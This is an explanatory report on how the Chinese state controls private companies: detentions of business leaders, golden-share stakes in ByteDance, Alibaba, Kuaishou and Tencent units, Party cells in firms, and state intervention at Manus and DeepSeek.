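The number of people in *liuzhi* has risen quickly. The South China Morning Post gives 26,000 for 2023 and The Economist about 38,000 for 2024. Li Xi, the head of the Party's discipline commission, reported 47,000 for 2025, an increase of about 80 percent in two years. These figures include officials as well as businesspeople. Local governments have been adding space to keep up. CNN found tenders and other documents for at least 218 new, renovated or expanded *liuzhi* centres between 2017 and November 2024.

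Counts of detained business leaders rely mostly on stock exchange filings and differ in whom they include. Caixin's *China Anti-Graft Investigators Detain Top Leaders of 17 Listed Firms This Year* (2024) counted chairpersons and controlling owners detained in 2024 up to mid-June. The Economist found 39 bosses of listed firms in *liuzhi* in the first nine months of 2025, already more than in all of 2024. A Financial Times count for 2024, cited by The Signal (2026), is much higher, at more than 80 companies, because it also includes other senior employees.

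Mainland exchanges list more than 5,000 companies, so even the highest count is under 2 percent of them in a year. But unlisted companies do not have to disclose a detention, and most of the businesspeople in *liuzhi* probably work for them, according to The Economist. Businesspeople whose companies are important to the military can be detained too. In September 2025 investigators took away Yu Faxin, whose company designs advanced chips for the armed forces.

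### Fishing for revenue

Some local authorities detain businesspeople to get money from their companies. When police go outside their own area to seize a company's funds, Chinese commentators call it "distant-sea fishing". *Local Fiscal Constraints and Grassroots Stability* (Greitens 2025) describes how police from Shunde, in Guangdong, travelled almost 1,000 kilometres to Wuhan in April 2023. They detained 25 employees of the company behind the voice-streaming app Banban, accused the company of running an illegal casino, and made the employees transfer 300 million yuan to an account linked to the Shunde police. The company denied the accusation. A year later, it closed the app, which had 36 million users.

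Local governments have lost much of their income from land sales, and Greitens finds that fines grew from about 8 percent of non-tax revenue in 2015 to about 12 percent in 2023. More than half of the 39 bosses in The Economist's count were held by investigators far from their headquarters, which a Chinese lawyer it interviewed took as a sign that the investigators were after money. The distance is at most weak evidence of that, because a company that bribes a hospital director in another province will also attract investigators from there.

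Beijing has objected to the practice since at least 2020, when the Ministry of Public Security barred officers from making arrests or seizing property outside their county without approval. A year later it banned them from using detention to force a settlement. Prosecutors began a national campaign in March 2025 and opened a website for complaints. The Private Economy Promotion Law also addresses cross-regional enforcement. Li Xi promised further action against it in 2026.

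These measures have not yet been shown to work. Prosecutors blocked improper seizures worth 570 million yuan in 2024, less than twice what Shunde's police took from one company. The amended Supervision Law also forbids investigators to interfere unlawfully in a business, but owners must complain to the supervision commission responsible and then to the one above it, rather than to a court. Local governments keep what their officers confiscate, which gives them a reason to seek more, so some Chinese commentators want the money to go to the central government.

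### Were they guilty?

Defenders of these detentions can argue that most of the famous owners had committed fraud, and the financial records at Anbang and Baoshang support this. The government would also deserve criticism if it left such people in charge of other people's savings.

Still, the convictions alone prove little, because Chinese courts acquit almost nobody. Gu Chujun, the former owner of Kelon, served seven years in prison before the Supreme People's Court partly cleared him. He told NPR (2025) that officials had arrested him to force the sale of the company. He has an interest in saying so, but the court's ruling makes his account harder to dismiss. The charges against Sun also seem to be at least partly a response to his criticism of officials.

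An owner's guilt also doesn't explain why he is investigated at a particular time. If bribery and creative accounting are common, the authorities can choose whom to investigate and when, and an owner who has broken the law has more reason to obey them. Many of the people they investigate never go to court. Sun Shaolong (2026) of Xinhua reports that the commissions opened cases against 33,000 suspected bribe-givers in 2025 and sent 4,306 people to prosecutors. Some of the others were no doubt still under investigation or had earned leniency by cooperating. But a founder can be detained for months, and perhaps lose his company, before a court considers whether he did anything wrong.

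## Special management shares at ByteDance and Alibaba

In April 2021 three state bodies jointly paid 2 million yuan, about $309,000, for 1 percent of the Beijing company that holds ByteDance's main media licences. The stake gave the state one of the company's three board seats and a veto over who runs the editorial side of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, without an arrest, court case or takeover order. Within two years, state investors bought similar stakes in two Alibaba units. These special management shares are more commonly called golden shares, a term from Western privatisations.

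### From state media to private platforms

Special management shares were originally a way to reduce the state's role in the economy. *China's New Way to Control Its Biggest Companies* (Wei, 2023) traces them to the reform agenda Xi Jinping issued in 2013. The state would give up its majority in media and other firms to private investors but keep a small stake with special rights. A state publisher, for example, could then raise private money while the Party kept a say in what it printed.

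Even in 2013 the leadership was not ready to give up control of news media. South China Morning Post's *China eases grip on media industry* reported that private and even foreign investors might be welcome, but that the Party's publicity departments or their investment units would still hold controlling stakes. The state has kept its majority in Chinese news media, according to the scholar Angela Xiao Wu, whose essay is the subject of Berkman Klein Center's *Golden shares in Chinese platforms* (2025). Special management shares spread to internet companies that had always been private, so they increased the state's role.

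In 2016 China's media regulator advised state groups to demand a stake of at least 1 percent, a board seat and the right to review content, according to a Financial Times article in the NZ Herald. On 2 May 2017 the CAC, the internet regulator, issued rules for online news to strengthen the management of online content, according to DigiChina's translation, *Internet News Information Service Management Regulations* (2017). Reuters (2021) reported that the rules made state-linked investment compulsory for "qualified" news providers. The data company Sayari says in *China’s Use of Golden Shares* (2024) that the CAC ordered every online news provider to adopt the special management share system. But limiting the requirement to "qualified" providers lets the CAC choose which companies need a state shareholder.

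From 2017, platforms needed a licence to distribute news, and a source told Reuters that officials had implied a special management share would help a company get one. ByteDance's news app Toutiao and three competitors all received licences within two years of agreeing to a share. ByteDance said its subsidiary had to accept the arrangement to obtain its licences.

Legally, the state buys an ordinary minority stake in a limited liability company. Its extra powers come from the company's charter, in which Chinese company law lets shareholders agree on rights that are out of proportion to the capital they put in. The terms can therefore differ between deals, and outsiders rarely see them. Company records do not label a holding as a special management share, so Sayari looks for clues such as a 1 percent stake, a state-owned buyer and a new director with no previous connection to the firm. These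 clues can take a year or more to appear in the register.

### The ByteDance stake

ByteDance agreed in late 2019 to sell the share, a source told Reuters, but the sale did not take place until 30 April 2021. The buyer was WangTouZhongWen (Beijing) Technology. Bloomberg's *Beijing Tightens Grip on ByteDance With Rare China Board Seat* (2021) lists the buyer's three owners as the China Internet Investment Fund, which the CAC controls; the national broadcaster, China Media Group; and an investment arm of the Beijing city government. China Media Group owns 30 percent of the buyer, according to Chinascope.

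The price had nothing to do with what ByteDance was worth. Nikkei Asia's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance* reported that the Beijing company raised its registered capital from 10 million to 200 million yuan at the time of the deal. The state paid exactly 1 percent of the new figure:

- 1 percent of 200 million yuan is 2 million yuan, or about $309,000.
- Investors valued the whole ByteDance group at $219 billion in March 2023, and 1 percent of that would be $2.19 billion.
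- A 1 percent stake in the group would therefore have cost roughly 7,000 times as much.

The state bought a stake in the company that holds the licences in ByteDance's variable interest entity structure, not in the offshore parent that also owns TikTok. A person familiar with the deal told Bloomberg that ByteDance had negotiated for this.

The other 99 percent belonged to another mainland company, Douyin Co. Ltd, in which ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, held almost all the shares. The Cayman Islands parent, ByteDance, has only contracts with the Beijing company, according to a company chart described in *ByteDance releases first public update to corporate structure since 2020* (Oreskovic, 2023). Some press reports described the ownership wrongly. Two years before ByteDance published the chart, South China Morning Post's *Chinese government takes minority stake, board seat* said that the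 parent still held the 99 percent.

### What the state's director can do

The state chose Wu Shugang as its director. He had worked mostly in propaganda since joining the Ministry of Education in 2007, according to the South China Morning Post, and had run the CAC division that supervised online commentary. He had also visited companies to lead study sessions on the Party and Xi. His background suggests the state cared more about what Douyin showed than about ByteDance's investments.

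The Financial Times obtained the Beijing company's charter, which gives Wu different powers over different decisions. The table combines its findings with what people close to the company told Wei about content:

| Decision | Power of the state's director |
|---|---|
| Business strategy and investment plans | One vote in three |
| Mergers and acquisitions | One vote in three |
| Distribution of profits | One vote in three |
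| Choice and pay of the top three executives | One vote in three |
| Appointment or dismissal of the editor-in-chief | Can block it |
| Content on Douyin and other apps | Can block it, according to people close to the company |
| Who chairs the content safety committee | Decides alone, and can take the post himself |
| When to hold an extra board meeting | Can call one at any time |

The other two directors can outvote Wu on some issues, presumably including most business decisions. For example, if they wanted the Beijing company to buy a games studio and Wu objected, he would lose by two votes to one. But they need his approval to replace the editor-in-chief.

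The Financial Times overstates this power by describing it as a right to appoint the editor-in-chief. Under the passage it quotes from the charter, the appointment or dismissal only "requires approval" from the state's director. That clause would let Wu reject his colleagues' candidates but not install his own. This is still a strong power, because the 2017 rules make the editor-in-chief responsible for all of a provider's news content.

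When Wu joined the board, ByteDance's editor-in-chief was Zhang Fuping, who was also secretary of the company's Party committee. The veto therefore protected someone the Party had good reason to trust.

The state's priorities may have changed since. By March 2023, according to Wei, the director came from the CAC bureau in charge of data security and algorithms. Either Wu had moved to that bureau or someone had replaced him.

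### Whether the share reaches TikTok

ByteDance says the Beijing company has "no ownership, visibility or input" in its global operations. The ownership claim is correct, because TikTok belongs to a separate branch of the group under the Cayman parent, and the Beijing company holds no shares in either. A March 2023 memo by the US House Energy and Commerce Committee nevertheless treated the Beijing company and the Cayman parent as the same firm.

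It is harder to check that the Beijing company has no input. The Jakarta Post's *TikTok seeks to reassure US lawmakers on data security* (2022) describes a letter in which TikTok told American senators that it had separated its app's code from Douyin's. But TikTok still shared some server code with other ByteDance products, including algorithms for recommending and moderating content. If officials had made Douyin change that code, the change could in principle have affected TikTok too, but there is no public evidence that this happened.

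Wei's sources, who were involved in policy discussions in Beijing, said the state bought the share partly to have a say over TikTok's recommendation algorithm after President Trump tried to force a sale of the app's American business in 2020. This is doubtful as the original motive, because ByteDance had reportedly agreed to the share in 2019. Officials may have asked for stronger rights later, before the deal closed. But China had restricted exports of recommendation technology in August 2020, so it could already block a transfer without a director at ByteDance.

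In May 2022 ByteDance changed the Beijing company's name to Douyin Information Service. The Information reported that ByteDance wanted to reduce confusion between the Chinese unit and the offshore parent. Sayari suggests that ByteDance may have been trying to hide its ties to the state, but that seems unlikely, since the chart ByteDance published less than a year later listed a 1 percent holding by "China State-Owned Enterprises".

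The share is more important than the dispute over TikTok can make it look. The Beijing company holds licences for Douyin, the group's biggest source of income, so the share would matter a great deal to ByteDance even if it never affected TikTok. About 80 percent of ByteDance's revenue came from mainland China in 2023, according to The China Project's *TikTok is mostly owned by Americans*.

### The Alibaba units

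Alibaba's first known special management share went to a provincial investor. In September 2022, a vehicle of the state-owned Zhejiang Media Group bought 1 percent of Youku Film and Television, part of Alibaba's video-streaming business, according to Reuters' *China acquires 'golden shares' in two Alibaba units* (2023). Jin Jun, general manager of one of the group's subsidiaries, joined the board.

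A few months later, WangTouSuiCheng, a vehicle of the CAC's fund, bought 1 percent of another Alibaba subsidiary, Guangzhou Lujiao Information Technology. Reuters dates the purchase to December 2022, while the Financial Times and Bloomberg's *Alibaba, Tencent Fall After Report Beijing Taking Golden Shares* (2023) both give 4 January 2023. The new director, Zhou Mo, has the same name as a mid-level CAC official and is probably the same person.

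Two people involved told the Financial Times that the CAC wanted tighter control of content at Youku and at UCWeb, Alibaba's web browser. Guangzhou Lujiao's registered business is "research and experimentation", however, which could suggest that the state also wanted a say in Alibaba's technology. A provincial broadcaster and the central regulator each acquired a position connected to Youku, perhaps because Zhejiang's stake gave the CAC no director of its own.

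Alibaba's entertainment business made up only about 4 percent of its revenue, according to Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown*. Alibaba's shopping sites and cloud business have other licence holders. The terms of the Alibaba shares are less clear than those at ByteDance because no charter is public. Zhou and Jin may have vetoes like Wu's, or only an ordinary director's vote.

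### The fund and its other shares

The China Internet Investment Fund is the central government's main buyer of special management shares, but it also makes ordinary investments. According to Yang and Goh (2021), the CAC and the finance ministry set it up in 2016 with a target of 100 billion yuan under management. State banks and companies supplied the money. Nikkei Asia reports that the fund started in 2017 with 30 billion yuan. The ByteDance stake would have cost less than a ten-thousandth of that 30 billion yuan, so price does not prevent the fund from buying more of these shares.

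The fund created a separate holding company for each of its best-known stakes. Sayari found the same people in official posts at several of these companies, which suggests that a small team oversees the shares. The holding company that bought into Tencent dates from July 2022, 15 months before the purchase.

| Company and unit | Date of 1 percent stake | State buyer | Known rights |
|---|---|---|---|
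| Weibo: Beijing Weimeng | April 2020 | China Internet Investment Fund | Can appoint one of three directors |
| ByteDance: Beijing ByteDance Technology | April 2021 | The fund, China Media Group and a Beijing city investor | One of three directors; veto over the editor-in-chief |
| Alibaba: Youku Film and Television | September 2022 | Zhejiang Media Group | A director |
| Kuaishou: Beijing Kuaishou Technology | October 2022 | Beijing Radio and Television Station | A director; Kuaishou denies a veto over business |
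| Alibaba: Guangzhou Lujiao | December 2022 or January 2023 | China Internet Investment Fund | A director |
| Tencent: Shenzhen Yayue | October 2023 | China Internet Investment Fund | None reported |

The Kuaishou and Tencent stakes were also cheap. Beijing's city broadcaster paid 1.01 million yuan for its share of the short-video company Kuaishou, according to Shen. Ye reported in *Beijing takes ‘golden share’ in a Tencent subsidiary, records show* that the Tencent stake cost 600,000 yuan.

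Companies have tried to influence which part of the state becomes their shareholder. Tencent wanted an investor from Shenzhen, its home city, and executives at the video site Bilibili wanted one from Shanghai. This fits the preference for local over central government investors that Colonnelli and his colleagues found. In Tencent's case, the CAC's fund bought the share instead.

Kuaishou may have got better terms from a city broadcaster. Reuters' *China’s Kuaishou says state broadcaster has no veto rights over business* reports that the company dismissed talk of a business veto as rumours. Kuaishou also said it was cooperating with the broadcaster on content, so its denial does not rule out a veto over what appears on the app.

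The practice has spread beyond media. A source told Reuters that the fund's stake in Full Truck Alliance, an app that matches lorries with cargo, was in effect a special management share. The ride-hailing company Didi was in talks about one in late 2021. Both firms held large amounts of transport data, which officials had begun to treat as a national asset. The 2017 rules on online news hardly explain a stake in a trucking app, so the state evidently does not need a specific rule to ask for a special management share.

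### AI developers

Several of the companies with special management shares also develop AI models. ByteDance makes the Doubao chatbot, Alibaba makes the Qwen models, Kuaishou makes the video generator Kling, and Tencent has its own models. The known shares are in subsidiaries that the state appears to have chosen for their media businesses or their data. No public evidence indicates that a state director votes on how these groups train their models.

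As of late 2026, there appear to be no public reports of a special management share at an independent AI developer such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or Zhipu. Such a share could exist without being reported, since ByteDance's took a year and a half to appear in the register and the charter terms of most deals are secret. But if a developer had accepted a state director several years ago, it would probably be known by now.

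Ordinary state investment in AI companies is much more common than special management shares and is easy to mistake for them. The China Internet Investment Fund lists AI among its priorities and has invested in SenseTime and CloudWalk, both known for facial recognition. Yang and Goh mention no special rights at either company. A fund that buys shares at market value to earn a return cannot reject an editor or chair a committee on content unless the company's charter gives it that right.

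If the CAC wanted such shares in AI developers, it could use its approval of public chatbots as leverage, much as it used news licences. Shares on the terms used for media firms would give it more say over a chatbot's answers than over research. To control training runs or the release of model weights, the state would need a different company charter, such as one requiring the consent of the state's director before the developer published a model.

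### How much influence the shares have had

Wu seems to have made little use of his seat at first. A single anonymous source told Reuters in December 2021, less than eight months after the deal, that he had an office at ByteDance but rarely attended meetings, and that the company usually dealt with the CAC directly. The charter required a board meeting only once a quarter, so there may have been only two or three by then. Wu could also approve an editor or chair the content committee without attending board meetings.

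The low attendance at board meetings is less reassuring because the CAC is in direct contact with ByteDance and has little need to send someone. The technology analyst Jeffrey Towson told Nikkei Asia that a 1 percent stake in ByteDance "doesn't change much", because control of Chinese media does not require ownership.

ByteDance's history supports him. In April 2018, three years before the sale, the broadcasting regulator ordered the company to close Neihan Duanzi, a popular app for sharing jokes. Zhang Yiming publicly apologised and promised to expand his team of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. The state could already shut down one of ByteDance's products and change how the company moderated the others.

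A special management share can give the state earlier influence and better information. Without one, a regulator often learns about a new feature when the public does and has to order changes afterwards. A state-appointed director can ask about the feature beforehand and see the company's plans. Meg Rithmire of Harvard Business School told The China Project that the government sometimes wants insight into a company, or "a seat at the table", rather than control. That probably describes the state's role in ByteDance's business decisions well, but it understates the state's role in content, where the charter gives the director real power.

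Nobody appears to have measured whether the shares change what users see. A researcher could compare Weibo's post deletions before and after April 2020 with those at a platform that had no state shareholder. But it would be difficult to isolate the director's influence, because the CAC was tightening its rules for all platforms in those years and the state took its share in Weibo early in the pandemic, when censors were unusually busy.

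The market's reaction is only slightly more informative. Bloomberg reported that Alibaba's and Tencent's shares fell in Hong Kong when news of the planned stakes broke in January 2023, then recovered most of the loss the same day. Investors may have decided that the stakes did not matter, or good news may have offset a real loss from the stakes. They also heard that day that the central bank was studying financial support for technology companies and that Didi's apps might soon return to app stores.

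The shares have most clearly hurt the companies abroad. Angela Xiao Wu argues that they ended up limiting the companies' ability to profit from global markets. ByteDance had to explain its 1 percent shareholder to American politicians who already distrusted TikTok. Scott Kennedy of the think tank CSIS told Wei that private Chinese companies now have to prove they are not agents of the state. But the TikTok dispute began before the state bought its share, so the share can explain only part of ByteDance's trouble in America.

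### After the crackdown

The Alibaba purchases came as Beijing was winding down the campaign against internet companies that had begun with Ant Group in 2020, so some observers saw the shares as a gentler replacement. Banny Lam, an analyst in Hong Kong, told Bloomberg that the news was slightly positive because a state shareholder could help Alibaba and Tencent enter new businesses and avoid another crackdown. On this view, a company exchanges a board seat in one subsidiary for more predictable regulation.

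Others expected the state's influence to last. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank in Washington, told Wei that technology companies faced a permanent rise in regulation and state intervention. A person at Tencent told the Financial Times that "the state is not going away". Feng Chucheng, a consultant in Beijing, compared the shares to a sword of Damocles hanging over the companies.

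The idea that special management shares replaced the crackdown fits Alibaba and Tencent but not the earlier deals. The CAC wrote its rules in 2017, ByteDance reportedly agreed to its share in 2019, and Weibo sold one in April 2020, all before the crackdown began. Purchases then became more frequent during the crackdown, so the state was using both methods at once.

Having a state shareholder has also done little to protect companies. The CAC's own fund already held its stake in Full Truck Alliance when the CAC began investigating the company in July 2021. Feng told Bloomberg that a state-backed investor would not be enough to let ByteDance list its shares, because the authorities were mainly worried about how much data it held.

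The evidence therefore favours the view that the state's control will last, at least over content. Unlike a fine, which a company pays once, a special management share has no known expiry date. The charter may be the weakest part of the arrangement, because shareholders with two-thirds of the votes can normally amend the charter of a Chinese limited liability company, and ByteDance's side has 99 percent. Unless the charter requires the state's consent to changes, ByteDance's side could vote to remove the director's special rights. It is very unlikely to try while Douyin needs its licences from the regulator whose fund owns part of the other 1 percent.

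## Party organisations inside private companies

Most large private Chinese companies have a Communist Party organisation. These organisations require no state shareholding, and owners cannot lawfully keep them out. ByteDance, for example, had a Party committee years before the state bought 1 percent of its Beijing subsidiary. The committee's secretary was the company's editor-in-chief. Some foreign observers describe these organisations as a chain of command from Beijing into the company, while others think companies host them mainly to show loyalty.

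### The three-member rule

The Party's constitution requires a Party organisation in any enterprise with at least three full Party members, according to the English text published by China Daily (2023). A small organisation is a branch, often called a cell, and a large company may have a committee with many branches under it. New recruits spend a year on probation before they count towards the three.

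Few sizeable companies fall below the three-member threshold. The Party had almost 101.3 million members at the end of 2025, or about one person in 14, according to BusinessToday's *China’s CPC Members Grows To 101 Million As Of 2025* (2026). At that rate, a company with about 42 employees would have three members. AI developers probably reach the threshold with fewer employees, because they hire from elite universities, where the Party recruits heavily.

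The rule also has a basis in state law. Article 18 of the National People's Congress' *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), in force since July 2024, provides for Party organisations in companies in accordance with the Party constitution. It requires companies to provide the "necessary conditions" for their activities, in practice things like a room, time and some money. The law covers only companies established in mainland China, so this duty applies to Alibaba's mainland subsidiaries but not to its parent in the Cayman Islands.

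The securities regulator CSRC's 2018 governance code also requires companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen to establish Party organisations, according to the shareholder adviser Glass Lewis.

### Whom a cell answers to

A cell answers to the Party organisation above it, often the committee of a city district or industrial park. The higher body decides whether to set up the cell and approves the election of its secretary, or can appoint one itself. Members may ask it to reconsider a decision, but if it refuses, they must carry the decision out and keep their disagreement private. Executives who belong to the Party must join a branch like any other member.

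This discipline applies to Party members and not to the company as such. Take an AI developer with 200 employees, of whom 20 are Party members, and suppose that the district committee wants it to delay the release of a model:

- The committee can instruct the cell to support a delay, and the 20 members must comply.
- If the founder is not a member, he can overrule them as their employer and release the model.
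- If he is a member, the Party can discipline him for refusing, with expulsion as the heaviest penalty.

In either case, the founder would have to consider what else the district could do to him with or without the party cell, such as withdrawing a subsidy.

### What cells do, and how state firms differ

Much of a cell's work is political education. Its members study Xi Jinping's speeches and Party policy, recruit new members, and listen to colleagues' complaints. Under the Party constitution, a cell in a private company must also lead the trade union and youth league, and "guide and oversee" the company's compliance with the law. The cell gives local officials a regular contact inside the company, which can also help an owner who needs a permit.

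A cell's role in personnel is limited. It can recommend talented people to the Party, and officials consult it before giving the company's owner a political post, such as a seat in a people's congress. But it has no general right to choose the company's managers.

In a state-owned firm the Party committee has much more power:

| | Private company | State-controlled company |
|---|---|---|
| Role under the Company Law | Carries out Party activities | Plays a "leading role" |
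| Major business decisions | No formal say | Discusses them, normally before the board votes |
| Senior managers | Owners and board choose them | Party bodies take part in choosing them |
| Party clauses in the charter | Voluntary | Compulsory since 2020 |

If a state-owned carmaker wants to build a factory abroad, its Party committee considers the plan first, and the directors who later vote on it often also sit on the committee. The Party constitution says that the committees of state firms "discuss and decide" major issues, which goes further than the Company Law. In a private carmaker, the board can approve the factory without asking the company's Party cell.

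The law firm Mayer Brown notes that Party committees also have the leading role in joint ventures with foreign investors if the state holds a controlling share. A 1 percent stake is not a controlling share, so the special management shares do not give the Party committees at ByteDance and Alibaba this role.

### How many companies have one

The Party's Organization Department reported that 1.86 million private firms, or 68 percent, had Party organisations at the end of 2016, along with about 70 percent of foreign-invested firms. The first two figures imply that the department counted only about 2.7 million private firms, when some 23 million were registered. It evidently left out most small companies, many of which had too few Party members to form a cell. The percentages are still often quoted as if they covered every company in China.

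More recent totals confirm that most private companies have no Party cell of their own. At the end of 2025 the Party had 5.43 million primary-level organisations, 181,000 more than a year earlier, according to EHangzhou's *CPC membership reaches over 101 million* (2026). These include organisations in villages, neighbourhoods and government departments. Even if each belonged to a different private company, they would cover about 9 percent of the 58 million private companies that CGTN reports. However, several small firms can share a branch, so the Party may reach more companies than this figure.

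Coverage is much higher among large companies. Surveys by the All-China Federation of Industry and Commerce, the official business association, have found Party organisations at more than 90 percent of the 500 largest private firms.

### The 2020 opinion on private business

In September 2020 the Party leadership issued an opinion on its "united front" work with private business, meaning its efforts to win over influential people outside the Party. Much of the document, which CSIS translated as *The General Office of the CCP Central Committee Issued Opinions*, concerns owners rather than companies. In it, the leadership calls private businesspeople "our people" and asks officials to build a core group who are "reliable and useful at critical moments". It also asks officials to keep a database of business representatives, with some preference for high-tech and strategic industries. Where a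 company has no Party organisation, county Party officials can contact and train its promising people directly.

The opinion calls for stronger Party building in private firms, but it gives Party cells no vote on business decisions. It also promises to correct wrongful cases against private owners' property.

Its most disputed passage encourages private firms to explore a "modern enterprise system with Chinese characteristics". Xi had used nearly the same phrase about state firms in 2016, explaining that it meant integrating Party leadership into all aspects of corporate governance. CSIS's *The Chinese Communist Party Targets the Private Sector* therefore concludes that the Party wanted similar representation in private companies. It also cites a speech by Ye Qing, a vice-chairman of the business federation, who proposed that a private company's Party group should control personnel decisions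 and audit the company.

Six years later, the law has not gone as far as Ye proposed. The 2023 Company Law gives Party organisations the leading role only in companies the state controls. The Private Economy Promotion Law of 2025 gives those in private firms a role in "political guidance", and it encourages, but does not require, suitable firms to adopt the modern enterprise system. CSIS was still right about the direction, since the phrase is now in a statute.

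### Party clauses in company charters

*Party Building or Noisy Signaling* (Lin and Milhaupt, 2021) provides the best evidence on how much say companies give the Party in their decisions. In 2015 the leadership told state-owned firms to write the Party's role into their charters, and in 2017 it circulated model clauses, which private firms did not have to adopt. Lin and Milhaupt searched the filings of all 3,446 non-financial companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen for amendments between 2015 and 2018, then read each amended charter and recorded which of ten model clauses it contained.

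About 90 percent of state firms had adopted at least some clauses, as had 143 private firms, or 5.9 percent. Among the companies that amended their charters, the clauses were distributed as follows:

| Clause | State firms | Private firms |
|---|---|---|
| Establish a Party committee | 99.7% | 98.6% |
| Fund Party activities | 90.3% | 80.0% |
| Board consults the committee first | 74.4% | 36.6% |
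| Management consults the committee first | 41.4% | 13.8% |
| Party can nominate directors and managers | 65.9% | 22.8% |
| Chairman is also Party secretary | 34.3% | 4.8% |

About 53 private firms promised that their boards would consult the Party. They made up a high share of the private firms that adopted the policy, but only roughly 2 percent of all private firms in the sample. About 33 private firms, or 1.4 percent, let the Party nominate directors and managers. The policy was aimed at listed state firms, but only about two-thirds of them had accepted board consultation.

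Private firms with political connections were more likely to amend their charters. Lin and Milhaupt counted a firm as connected if a director or the chief executive had once held a government or Party post of at least division level, a middle rank. By this definition, 64 percent of the private firms that amended their charters were connected, compared with 47 percent of those that did not. After allowing for other differences between firms, a connection raised the probability of amendment by almost three percentage points, a large increase given that the average was under six percent. But connections made little difference to which clauses a firm chose. Lin and Milhaupt conclude that most private firms that amended their charters wanted to signal loyalty without giving the Party a formal role in their decisions.

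State shareholding mattered more for the content. Private firms in which the state directly owned more shares adopted more clauses, especially those on personnel. Large private adopters chose a mix of clauses similar to state firms', while small ones mostly adopted symbolic clauses. The signalling explanation is therefore weakest for large private firms, the kind that can afford to train advanced AI models.

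Shareholders sometimes resisted the amendments. In January 2017 the state-owned developer Tianjin Real Estate Development failed to get the two-thirds of votes it needed to pass one. The state-assets agency SASAC responded by pausing amendments at firms in which the state held less than two-thirds of the shares, which suggests that the government took the clauses seriously. The company tried again that May and won almost unanimously.

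The data end in 2018, a year before the Party leadership first issued an opinion calling on private firms to establish Party committees, so more firms may have adopted clauses since. A charter also shows only what a company has promised. Its board might consult the Party committee without such a clause, or have one and treat consultation as a formality.

### Effects on pay, staffing and performance

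Studies of how Party organisations affect company results are less conclusive. Ma Lianfu and colleagues found in 2013 that listed state firms whose Party committees took part in governance had more surplus staff, but less excessive executive pay and a smaller pay gap between managers and workers. Among private firms, Dong Zhiqiang and Wei Xiahai found in 2018 that those with Party organisations protected employees' rights better. Both results fit the organisations' official duties towards workers. But large, well-run companies are more likely to have a Party organisation and to treat their staff well, so the Party organisation may not be the cause.

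In Lin and Milhaupt's figures, private adopters and non-adopters earned almost the same return on assets, about 5 percent. Most of these returns date from 2016, before the model clauses existed, so they do not settle the question of performance either. They do suggest that the companies that used the clauses to seek political favour were not mainly struggling ones.

A better study would compare companies just above the three-member threshold with companies just below it, since the two groups should otherwise be similar. It would need membership records that companies rarely publish.

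### Technology companies and AI developers

The clearest evidence of a Party organisation's influence at a technology company concerns content at ByteDance. In his April 2018 apology over the closed joke app, Zhang Yiming also promised to strengthen Party building and to educate all staff in the Party's values. That month the Party secretary, Zhang Fuping, reportedly told a Party meeting at the company that correct political direction should reach every product line. Because he was also editor-in-chief, he could act on this himself without having to persuade another executive.

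Huawei has had a Party committee since the 1990s. The company says the committee deals with staff ethics and takes no part in business decisions. Outsiders cannot verify this, but it fits with the fact that the committee's long-time secretary, Zhou Daiqi, was also Huawei's chief ethics and compliance officer. In 2018, People's Daily revealed that Alibaba's Jack Ma was a Party member. His membership did not prevent the clash over Ant Group two years later.

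Much less is known about independent AI developers. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI almost certainly employ enough Party members to need a cell, but no public account appears to describe a cell influencing what either company trains or releases. As developers go public, their charters may provide more evidence. An investor could check the charter of a mainland developer such as StepFun for the ten model clauses, most importantly the one on board consultation.

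A charter would still not show which executives hold Party posts. In a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Lin and Milhaupt called for US-listed Chinese companies to disclose their directors' rank in the government or Party, and any position on the company's own Party committee. Such disclosure would help outsiders identify cases like Zhang Fuping's, though only at listed companies.

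### Command or loyalty

If Party cells gave the Party control of private companies, there should be cases of Party committees overruling owners. No such case at a technology company is publicly known. The state took control of Anbang, HNA and Unigroup by other means, and the official who ran HNA became head of its Party committee only after about a year in charge. At Baoshang Bank, the Party secretary served the main shareholder.

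*Foreign Political Interference in the Governance of Listed Companies* (Chen and Lin, 2021) describes Party building as an attempt to strengthen the Party's control of listed companies, so cells should not be dismissed as a mere show of loyalty. This is compatible with the signalling explanation, because the Party may want control while most private owners concede as little as they safely can. Lauren Yu-Hsin Lin co-wrote both studies.

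Through a cell, the Party gains information and a group of employees who must follow its instructions. At an AI developer, members could tell officials about a planned model or about colleagues who intended to move abroad, possibly without the founder ever finding out. They could not order a training run unless they also held management posts with the authority to do so.

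## State orders and state money at AI developers: Manus and DeepSeek

In April 2026 the Chinese government ordered the American company Meta to give up Manus, an AI start-up in Singapore that Meta had bought four months earlier, and Meta complied. That autumn, state-owned companies joined a 105.5 billion yuan investment in DeepSeek, the Hangzhou developer whose cheap and capable models drew worldwide attention in early 2025. Neither case was a takeover, and the founders still run both companies. But the government decided who could own Manus even though the state had no known stake in it. At DeepSeek, the investment has so far given the state almost no votes.

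### Manus leaves China

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports without step-by-step instructions. According to a Chinese disputes lawyer writing for the legal publisher Chambers, engineers at Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, which opened in April 2022, built the early version. The founder, Xiao Hong, still held 28 percent of that company in early 2025. A Singapore company with the same name opened in about 2023 and became the app's official developer.

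Manus launched in March 2025. Within about two months, the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment and took a board seat. That summer the company moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. It also laid off staff in China and removed its Chinese online presence, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and annual recurring revenue of more than $100 million.

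Meta acquired Manus on 29 December 2025 and said the start-up would shut down its operations in China (Fortune, 2026). The companies never disclosed the price, which Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 28)* (2026) estimated at around $2 billion. Other press estimates were as high as $2.5 billion.

### The order to undo the sale

On 8 January 2026 the commerce ministry said that it and other departments would check whether the purchase complied with the rules on technology exports, data transfers and outbound investment. On 27 April the foreign investment security review office of the NDRC, China's planning agency, prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to revoke it. The announcement in Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) is one sentence long. The decision itself gave no reasons and named no party, according to Chambers.

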